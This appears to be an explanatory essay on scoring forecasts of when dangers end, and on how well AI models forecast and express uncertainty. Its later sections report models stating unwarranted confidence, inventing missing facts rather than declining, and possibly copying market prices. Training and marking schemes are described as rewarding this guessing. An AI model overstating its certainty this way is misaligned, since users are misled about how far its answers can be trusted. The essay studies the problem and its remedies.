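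The logarithmic score avoids this by taking the natural logarithm of that probability. The score is zero or negative, and higher is better. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting tournaments, also explains it with a die. Over many rolls, a forecaster who gives a six a 17% chance averages −0.45, compared with −0.50 for 30% and −0.54 for 5%. A forecaster who says 0% scores minus infinity the first time a six comes up.

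For an end date, the logarithmic score takes one of two forms:

- If the danger ended after a time t, the score is ln f(t). Here f(t) is the probability density at t, which is the hazard rate multiplied by S(t).
- If the danger is still going on after a time c, the score is ln S(c), the logarithm of the probability that it would last at least that long.

In effect, Wolpert and colleagues fitted their lava-dome curve by choosing the one with the best total logarithmic score on past eruptions.

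The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats an end-date forecast as a long series of yes-or-no questions: has the danger ended by day 1, by day 2, and so on? The forecast probability of "yes" for day t is F(t) = 1 − S(t). The outcome E(t) is 0 until the danger ends and 1 afterwards. For each day, the scorer squares the difference between the two, which gives the Brier score, a common score for yes-or-no forecasts. The CRPS adds up these squares over time:

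CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − E(t))² dt.

The CRPS is measured in days, and lower is better. For a forecast that names a single date with certainty, it equals the number of days by which the date was wrong.

If the danger is ongoing, the scorer can add up the squares only to the present day. To keep the score proper, the scorer must stop at the same day for dangers that have already ended. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their average score by understating the chance of a very long danger, because that chance would worsen their score when the danger ended early but not improve it when the danger lasted.

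Both scores reward sharpness as well as calibration. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

### A narrow and a wide forecast

Suppose two forecasters assess a danger on the day it begins. Both give a median duration of 30 days, and both use the log-logistic curve from the Etna study, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/30)^β). The narrow forecast has β = 8, which gives a 90% interval of 21 to 43 days. The wide forecast has β = 1 and a 90% interval of about two days to 19 months.

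On day 90 the danger is continuing. The narrow forecast gave this outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 3⁸), or one in 6,562, so its logarithmic score is −8.8. The wide forecast gave it a probability of one in four, so its score is −1.4. The table compares this outcome with two others, with the CRPS added up to day 90 in every case.

| Outcome | Log score: narrow | Log score: wide | CRPS: narrow | CRPS: wide |
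|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended on day 30 | −2.7 | −4.8 | 1.5 days | 10.9 days |
| Ended on day 50 | −6.0 | −5.4 | 15.6 days | 13.7 days |
| Still going on day 90 | −8.8 | −1.4 | 55.4 days | 29.3 days |

(Logarithmic scores are comparable only within a row, because the first two rows use a density per day and the last uses a probability.)

The narrow forecast gets the better logarithmic score if the danger ends between about day 20 and day 46. If the wide curve describes the true chances, that happens only 21% of the time. The narrow forecaster also loses more from a bad miss than they gain from a hit. It would take four dangers that ended on exactly day 30 to make up for the one that was still going at day 90, or three under the CRPS. The CRPS penalizes extreme confidence less. A forecaster certain of day 30 would have a CRPS of 60 days by day 90, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

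If a scorer waited until the danger ended, the narrow forecast would go unscored even after the danger had outlasted it. A ranking that included only dangers that have ended would therefore favour forecasters who expect dangers to be short.

### Why one event cannot show calibration

The outcome on day 90 is strong evidence against the narrow forecast but weak evidence that the wide one was calibrated. The wide forecast gave the danger a 25% chance of lasting that long, but the same outcome could easily have occurred if the true chance had been 50% or 90%.

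Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so checking it takes many cases. If events given a 30% chance happen 40% of the time, a scorer needs about 170 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the error with a standard test. Few kinds of danger have that many cases, so scorers often pool different kinds.

Pooling assumes that the forecaster's errors are similar across the pool. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 50 eruptions and 50 epidemics a 30% chance of ending within a month, and five of the eruptions and 25 of the epidemics do. The total is 30 out of 100, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated but is badly wrong about both kinds of danger. Pooling also assumes that nobody chose the cases because of how they turned out, and that the forecaster used much the same method throughout. An AI company that replaces its model every few months may never have enough cases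 to score any one version.

Statisticians test complete survival functions with D-calibration (the D stands for "distribution"). For each danger that has ended, the scorer looks up the probability the forecast gave that it would last at least that long. If the wide forecast's danger ends on day 10, that probability is 75%. Across many calibrated forecasts, these probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with about a tenth in each ten-point band. If too many fall in the lowest band, dangers are lasting longer than the forecasts predicted.

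For an ongoing danger, the scorer knows only that the final figure will be lower than the present one, so the scorer divides the case among the bands that the final figure could still fall into. The wide forecast stands at 25% on day 90, so 40% of the case goes into the lowest band, 40% into the next and 20% into the one above that. The narrow forecast's case goes entirely into the lowest band. A statistical test then gives a p-value, which is the probability of finding bands at least this uneven if the forecasts were calibrated. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as a failure.

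Forecasts can pass the test without being useful. A forecaster who gave every eruption the same curve, based on all past eruptions, could pass without distinguishing short eruptions from long ones. The result also depends on the number of cases, so forecasts with a small error can fail on 10,000 cases and forecasts with a large error can pass on 14.

### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on many yes-or-no questions. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

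The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were about 15%. None of these results shows a difference in accuracy, but they do not prove there is none, since a small difference could be hard to detect.

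Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of conflict events. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI had caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

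Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats. The superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. The AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

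In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a superforecaster also objects that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. This would be more convincing if only one system had caught up. By July, systems from three companies were level with the superforecasters on the overall score, and 17 entries were ahead of them in early results on dataset questions.

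The objection that AI systems may be copying market prices is harder to dismiss. The questions from prediction markets come with a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. In August, the copied price would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

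Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price when tested on their own, which is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying does not explain why Cassi's system did about as well as they did.

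Ordinary models forecast much worse without a market price. On the same market questions, the institute's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%. These models were simpler than the leading systems, but someone who asks a chatbot about an eruption that began yesterday will usually have no market price to give it.

Comparing scores from different dates can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April, when the best AI scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen by 4.7 points, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the drop to the way the benchmark rescales scores as its pool of questions changes.

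In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament lasting about four months, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the comparison does not rely on an old human baseline. On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

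The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compared such results to exhibition matches. As late as July, Good Judgment pointed out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten AI by a wide margin in all of Metaculus's quarterly contests. But ForecastBench and the Cup have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion. In November, Alexander wrote that specialised AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind.

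### What yes-or-no questions leave out

Most questions in these tests are about whether something will happen by a date weeks or months away. One question in the Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. A question such as "Will the eruption end by 1 August?" tests the survival function on a single day, so its score covers only one of the squared errors that make up the CRPS.

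A near deadline also leaves the long tail untested. For a new lava-dome eruption, the heavy-tailed curve from the 2016 study gives a 78% chance of lasting more than four months, and an exponential curve with the same median gives 84%. It would take nearly 300 eruptions to tell the two apart reliably at that deadline. For the chance of lasting more than ten years, the curves give 17% and 0.6%. A forecaster using the wrong curve could therefore do well on four-month questions and still badly mislead people deciding whether to rebuild their homes elsewhere.

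Forecasts with longer deadlines would test this, but they take years to score. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that span years. Capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test that rigorously.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions and a new round of superforecasts in the fall of 2026, but neither seems to have appeared by early December. A quantile question might ask for the dates by which a danger has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having ended. Xu and colleagues note that forecasters usually score such answers with the pinball loss. For the 90% date, each day the danger lasts beyond the forecast adds 0.9 points to the penalty, while each day it ends early adds 0.1.

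Many end dates also depend on what people do, so a health ministry may need to know how long an epidemic would last if schools reopened. When the institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

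### How long cancer patients will live

The most direct evidence on durations comes from medicine. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned the records of about 23,000 people with cancer into short written descriptions. They then asked language models for each person's survival function, the probability of being alive at six-month intervals over the next ten years.

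The patients were divided into ten groups by cancer type, of which there were five, and by source, which was either a public dataset called MSK-CHORD or the private records of Providence, an American hospital network. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no special training for the task. The researchers compared it with random survival forests, statistical models that combine many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each group on other patients from the same source.

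GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was close to that of the trained models in several groups. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, its estimates were wrong by 2.35 years on average, compared with 2.16 for the trained model. For prostate cancer in the same dataset, it did better than the trained model, with an average error of 5.52 years against 6.58. It did worse for colorectal cancer at Providence, with 7.71 years against 6.54. Many patients were still alive when the data ended, so these errors depend partly on the researchers' estimates of when those patients would die.

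Average error is a poor measure of whether a model can tell patients apart, so the researchers used the concordance index for this. It is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the model correctly picks the one who will die sooner, and guessing would give 0.5. GPT-5.6-Sol scored lower than the trained model in all ten groups. Even for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, where GPT-5.6-Sol had the smaller average error, its index was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the trained model.

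It also failed the D-calibration test in all ten groups. In the paper's table, nine of the p-values are below 0.001 and the tenth is 0.01. The results section matches the table, but the discussion describes the model as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence. That appears to be a mistake, since both p-values are below 0.001.

The trained models passed in all five MSK-CHORD groups but in only one Providence group. Some Providence groups were so large, with 9,280 test patients for breast cancer, that even modest errors could cause a failure. Group size explains GPT-5.6-Sol's failures in MSK-CHORD less well, because the trained models passed when tested on the same 600 to 1,600 patients per group.

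GPT-5.6-Sol's average survival curves matched the real ones well for the first three to five years, but after that they increasingly underestimated survival for nearly every kind of cancer. The same bias in forecasts of a long danger would make it seem likely to end sooner than it really was. Asking again would not reveal the bias, because the predicted survival time for a typical patient varied by only about 0.2 years when the researchers repeated the test three times.

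Cancer is also a favourable case for a language model because doctors have published survival rates for many thousands of similar patients. A model asked about an unusual eruption or a new virus has far less data to use.

### Timelines for a war in progress

Wars offer no such collection of similar cases. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied how language models assessed the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. They tested the models at 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, giving them only news published before each moment. Because the war also began after the models' training data ended, the models could not know what came next.

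At each moment, the researchers asked how and when the conflict would most likely wind down. They summarised the answers by phase. The table shows the earliest and latest phases.

| Model | 27–28 February | 6 March |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1–4 weeks to tactical de-escalation, 1–3 months to an interim framework | 2–4 weeks to the first meaningful de-escalation, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–8 weeks of intense combat before a ceasefire framework | 6–12 weeks to a formal framework |
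| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 2–4 weeks for the decisive phase, 1–3 months for a transition of power | 4–8 weeks of high-intensity pressure, 3–6 months until hostilities cease |
| Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | 2–6 weeks to de-escalation and political transition | 4–8 weeks to de-escalation, then a frozen conflict |

Before the first strikes, all the models predicted a fairly quick diplomatic settlement. A week into the war, they predicted that economic pain and weapons shortages would force a fragile pause, with any lasting settlement months or years away. Claude's window for a framework moved from 14 March–25 April to 17 April–29 May. GPT-5.4's first date hardly moved, and its forecast changed mainly by adding a frozen conflict afterwards.

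Nobody could score these timelines properly, even with a full history of the war. They have no probabilities attached, and the models were forecasting different things because the researchers' question did not define an end and each model used its own definition. If a ceasefire counts as de-escalation, one in the fifth week after 6 March would fall inside the range for Qwen and Kimi but outside GPT-5.4's. It would also come too early to test Claude's forecast, which was for a formal framework that might follow weeks later or never.

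The study also included 42 yes-or-no questions that could be checked, at least provisionally, within a week or more. The models scored an average of 0.72 on these, compared with 0.50 for always answering 50%. They did best on questions about the war's economic effects, averaging 0.79. The four questions from 6 March, which included whether Iran would seek a ceasefire and whether the fighting would become less intense, were among the hardest, with an average of 0.61.

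However, this study scores a model by the probability it gave to what happened, the same rule that rewards giving a die a 0% chance of landing on six. If a model estimates that an event has a 70% chance, its expected score is 0.58 if it reports 70% and 0.70 if it reports 100%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the score and advise against using it to rank the models. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 0.63, but its forecasts may simply have been more cautious than the others. Some language model training similarly rewards confident guessing.

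### Earlier studies of ranges and updating

Two 2025 studies tested skills that an end-date forecast needs, though with models that are now well behind the best. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could estimate 178 quantities, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of health conditions. The models had to give a full probability distribution for each quantity. Few of the quantities were likely to appear in the training data, so the models had to reason from related facts.

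The estimates were about as good as those from a random sample of five people, companies or job advertisements from the relevant group. When the researchers started with the estimates of one model, o4-mini, and updated them with five real observations, the updated estimates were better than those from the same five observations alone in about 70% of cases. This suggests that forecasters could use a language model's estimate as a first guess during an eruption or epidemic, then correct it with measurements.

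The stated uncertainty was less reliable. With a calibrated bell curve, about 80% of true values lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. For the financial quantities, it took about three standard deviations to cover 80% of true values, even with the best models, so their ranges were less than half as wide as they should have been. Some salary ranges were too wide. A model's confidence often predicted its accuracy poorly, and changing the instructions made little difference.

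An end-date forecast also has to change as evidence arrives. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave models 1,613 pairs, each containing a forecasting question and a later news item. They compared each model's change in probability with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus. This measures agreement with a crowd that may be wrong, but it avoids judging an update by an outcome that nobody could yet know.

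The models generally changed their forecasts too little. In the best case, a model moved in the same direction as the crowd, or stayed put when the crowd did, only 35% of the time. Choosing at random between up, down and no change would give 33%. When the researchers asked for the direction instead of probabilities, the best result rose to 49%. The larger models did worse when given all the news since the question opened instead of just the latest item.

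These were small open models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that won places in the Metaculus Cup. The models in the war study were much larger, and most changed their timelines considerably within a week. Those changes followed dramatic news, but an end-date forecast must also change as a danger goes on without any news. Neither study separately tested whether models make that second kind of change.

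## Why language models overstate or obscure what they do not know

In August 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN asked ChatGPT when the war in Ukraine would end. ChatGPT gave a 25–30% chance that large-scale fighting would stop by the end of 2026, 50–55% for 2027, and 20–25% for 2028 or later, according to Charter97's *Искусственный интеллект предсказал, когда закончится война в Украине* (2026). Another Ukrainian outlet asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same question that summer, and none named a date, according to Telegraf's *Коли закінчиться війна в Україні*.

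### The answers on Ukraine

The percentages in UNIAN's answer form a rough survival function: as of 22 August, the fighting had a 70–75% chance of lasting into 2027 and a 20–25% chance of lasting into 2028. The answer defines the end as a halt to large-scale fighting, which a peace treaty might follow much later, but does not specify how long the halt must last to count.

It also gives little basis for the numbers. The article's main reason, that Moscow's and Kyiv's positions were far apart, explains why the fighting was unlikely to stop soon, but not why it would probably stop by the end of 2027. Gott's rule, which uses only the war's length so far, then four and a half years, gives a 7% chance that the war ends by the close of 2026 and a 77% chance that it lasts into 2028. There may be good reasons to depart from such a crude rule, but a reader cannot tell what they were. The article also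 cites a prediction-market estimate of about 22% by December, close to the chatbot's figure for 2026. If the chatbot saw that estimate, its own figure may add little information.

The model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as the cheapest of the three models in its series. Sol, the model in the cancer-survival study, is the most capable of the three, so its test results do not show how well Luna forecasts.

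The chatbots Telegraf questioned mostly listed factors. ChatGPT answered that full peace was very far off, that a truce might come sooner, and that the timing depended on the front, politics, allies and the economy. Gemini described a war of attrition in which the fighting might ease without bringing lasting peace, and Claude pointed to the number of variables. These answers are reasonable, but much of their content would have been equally true in 2023. A reader learns that a truce differs from peace, but not whether to expect a truce within months or years.

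Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec wojny na Ukrainie?* describes an earlier test by the same agency, in which Claude predicted that the war would end in late 2026 or early 2027. The model version and the wording of the question may both have changed between the tests, so they cannot show why the later answer had no date. UNIAN's own account of the earlier test, *Искусственный интеллект рассчитал дату, когда закончится война*, labels the forecasts as entertainment and advises readers not to base decisions about their lives, health or money on them.

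The choice of options and models also affects the answer. In Opper's *When will war in ukraine end?*, all six AI models polled picked 2027 when they had to choose one option. At least one cited the others' votes as a reason, so the six answers were not independent. In a Japanese-language poll on the same site, *ウクライナ戦争はいつ終わりますか?*, 17 of 21 models chose "2030 or later".

### Internal probabilities, verbalised confidence and tone

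A model's confidence in an answer can mean the probabilities it computes while writing, the percentage it states, or how sure its prose sounds. The three can differ for the same answer, and researchers measure each differently.

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. Multiplying these probabilities along a phrase gives the phrase's probability, which depends on wording as well as meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates this with a medical example. A model might give "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. If someone rewords the prompt, the figures might become 20% and 40%. The two phrases mean the same thing, and their total is 60% both times. To find the probability a model gives to an end date,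 a researcher would have to add up the probabilities of "in 2027", "next year" and every other phrase with that meaning.

Even the total is only the probability that the model will write something, which may differ from the probability that what it writes is true. Dixon therefore fits a correction on cases where the right probability is known. In the medical example, a 60% probability of urgent wording might become a 51% chance that the case is urgent. In tests with two models, the corrected figures were more accurate than the percentages the same models printed when asked. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the corrected figures little, but reordering the evidence still affected them.

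Many companies do not reveal token probabilities, so researchers often ask a model the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) split each answer into separate claims and generated 20 more answers. A second model judged whether each new answer supported each claim, and unclear cases counted as half. If 11 of the 20 answers support the claim that the fighting will stop in 2027 and the other nine contradict it, the model's internal confidence in that claim is 55%. The score measures consistency, so a false claim also gets 100% if all 20 answers support it.

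Verbalised confidence is easier to collect, since the researcher only has to ask the model for a percentage. The figures in UNIAN's answer are verbalised confidence. To measure tone, Liu and colleagues had a model rate how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. They chose the model and its instructions by comparing its ratings with people's, and the best combination produced ratings that had a correlation of about 0.67 with the human ones.

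They then scored how well tone matched internal confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Suppose the model's internal confidence is 55%. If it writes "The fighting will stop in 2027", which has a decisiveness of 1, the score is 0.55. If it writes "The fighting will probably stop in 2027", and the judge rates the decisiveness of that sentence at 0.6, the score is 0.95.

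Liu and colleagues weighted every level of internal confidence equally so that a model could not score well just by being decisive on easy questions. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models they tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten sets of questions. The models often wrote with almost complete certainty even when their repeated answers disagreed.

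Instructions helped somewhat. The best of several simple prompts for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its own confidence before answering improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and people preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

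Making a model's confidence more accurate does not necessarily make its tone more faithful. Liu and colleagues tried three methods designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy. On one set of factual questions, two methods cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The third, temperature scaling, lowered it only to 0.53 and raised faithfulness in several other tests.

Internal probabilities can also be worse than stated ones. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) had models reason about a forecasting question and then answer "Yes" or "No". They used the probability the model assigned to "Yes" as its forecast. For one Llama model, the calibration error (the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened) was 0.27 with this method and 0.12 with the percentages the model stated. By the time the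 model reached "Yes" or "No", its written reasoning had usually settled on one side, which pushed the probability towards 0% or 100%. Dixon's better results came from probabilities corrected against known cases, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

Confident prose can overstate what a language model knows, and a list of factors can hide an estimate the model could have given. The outlets that asked about Ukraine published only text, so the models' internal probabilities are unknown. Luna's 50–55% for 2027 might have become 30% or 80% if UNIAN had asked 20 times. Telegraf's chatbots might have given usable percentages if the outlet had asked for them.

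### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from OpenAI, offers an explanation for overconfident answers. It starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

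Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. But most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct therefore has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero. As a result, a model that always guesses will tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select for guessing.

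The same marking rewards false precision. A student unsure of a date may write "September 30" in an exam because "sometime in autumn" would earn no marks.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state this rule in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should not. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, which is a slip.)

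The table shows both schemes applied to the Ukraine question, using assumed probabilities of 27% for 2026, 51% for 2027 and 22% for later. These fit the ranges in UNIAN's answer and add up to 100%.

| Answer | Chance of being correct | Expected score: right-or-wrong marking | Expected score: penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2027" | 51% | 0.51 | −0.96 |
| "By the end of 2027" | 78% | 0.78 | 0.12 |
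| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 |
| "Eventually" | nearly 100% | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

If the examiner accepts only a single year, a model can expect a higher score for "2027" than for "I don't know" under right-or-wrong marking, but a lower one when wrong answers are penalised. If the examiner accepts a range, answering is still better than "I don't know" even with the penalty, because "by the end of 2027" has a positive expected score. But the useless answer "eventually" scores best under both schemes. A test of end dates would therefore also have to reward sharpness, as the proper scoring rules in the previous section do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" ignores degrees of error and of uncertainty.

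In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring affects the choice of method. They used 4,326 factual questions and a safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a stated one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

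This shows that ordinary marking can discourage a useful safeguard, but it does not show how much of the overconfidence in today's chatbots comes from marking. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and may deliberately reward caution. The theory fits factual questions best, because a forecasting test that uses the Brier score already gives a model a reason to report its real uncertainty.

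### Whether reasoning helps models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are worse than other models at noticing when a question has no answer. The extra steps might have been expected to help. The study tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. Some lacked essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Others rested on false assumptions or asked about things that nobody knows.

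To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. When the researchers removed essential facts from mathematics problems, the reasoning models often invented them. Letting one model reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better at declining unanswerable ones.

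The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved, but fail to decline when it can't. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers and uses only questions that have correct answers. In a family of models whose developers had released the model from every stage of training, abstention fell at the stage that used such rewards.

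The models did much better on questions with no known answer than on questions with missing details or false assumptions, and came close to a perfect score on one set of unknown-answer questions. "When will the war end?" mainly has no known answer, so the average result probably overstates the problem for end dates. But the question can also leave "end" undefined, and the models were worse at noticing gaps like that. Instructions describing when to decline to answer helped both reasoning and ordinary models, with little increase in unnecessary refusals.

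In a newer study, Kalai and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have scored higher. These models were released in 2025 and have since been replaced. The Telegraf answers show that newer chatbots can decline to name a date, but too few answers were published to show how often they do.

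### Training that rewards calibration

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, which here acts as a penalty.

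Suppose the model's best answer is "2027", with a 51% chance of being right. Without the Brier term, the expected reward is 0.51 whatever confidence the model states. With it, stating 100% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and stating 51% gives 0.26. In general, an answer with probability p of being right gets its highest expected reward, p², when the stated confidence q equals p. Since p² is highest for the answer most likely to be right, the model cannot increase its expected reward by choosing a worse answer that it can be more certain about.

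The choice of penalty matters because some proper scoring rules would reward an answer that is certain to be wrong more than an honest one. With a logarithmic penalty, the honest answer "2027, 51%" would have an expected reward of about −0.18, while answering "1950" with 0% confidence would score zero, because a wrong answer given 0% confidence incurs no penalty. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed one point.

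Damani and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant ones to create uncertainty. The table compares this model with the untrained model and with one trained only to be correct. The unfamiliar questions came from six other datasets.

| Training | Calibration error: familiar questions | Calibration error: unfamiliar questions |
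|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary training (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half that of ordinary training, but at 0.21 it was still large. A model with that error might be right only 59% of the time when it states 80% confidence. The model trained with the new reward also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. For example, such a model might give a 60% chance that the danger will end in 2026 and a 60% chance that it will end in 2027.

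Questions about unusual dangers are almost by definition unfamiliar, so the weaker result is more relevant. The method also produces one answer with one confidence, whereas an end-date forecast needs a probability for every period. Damani and colleagues note that scoring every possible answer is usually impractical. It may be easier for end dates, because a developer could divide the future into a few periods and use a proper scoring rule to reward the whole set of probabilities. Finding enough finished cases to train on is harder, especially for dangers that last for years.

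Training models to forecast can have the same limit. Dai and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 5,120 forecasting questions with a proper scoring rule. On questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, its calibration error was 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the original model. On questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the original. A smaller model with different forecasting training improved on Kalshi, so the outcome depends on the training.

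### Recalibration after training

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still correct its stated probabilities. If past events that the model put at 90% happened only 75% of the time, the simplest correction is to replace 90% with 75%. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a smooth curve to many such cases and applies it to all later forecasts. This does not change how the forecasts rank. If the model wrongly gives a truce in March a higher probability than an election in April, the truce will still have the higher probability after the correction.

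Dai and colleagues designed a more flexible correction, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A small language model takes the question and another model's forecast and returns a distribution over the event's probability. The distribution's average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, but their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. The wider distribution suits cases where new information could easily change the forecast.

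The calibrator could not learn how wide to make the distribution from outcomes alone, because each event either happens or does not. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it on the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and on price movements on Polymarket. This approach treats disagreement as a sign of ignorance, which is often reasonable but can fail if everyone makes the same mistake.

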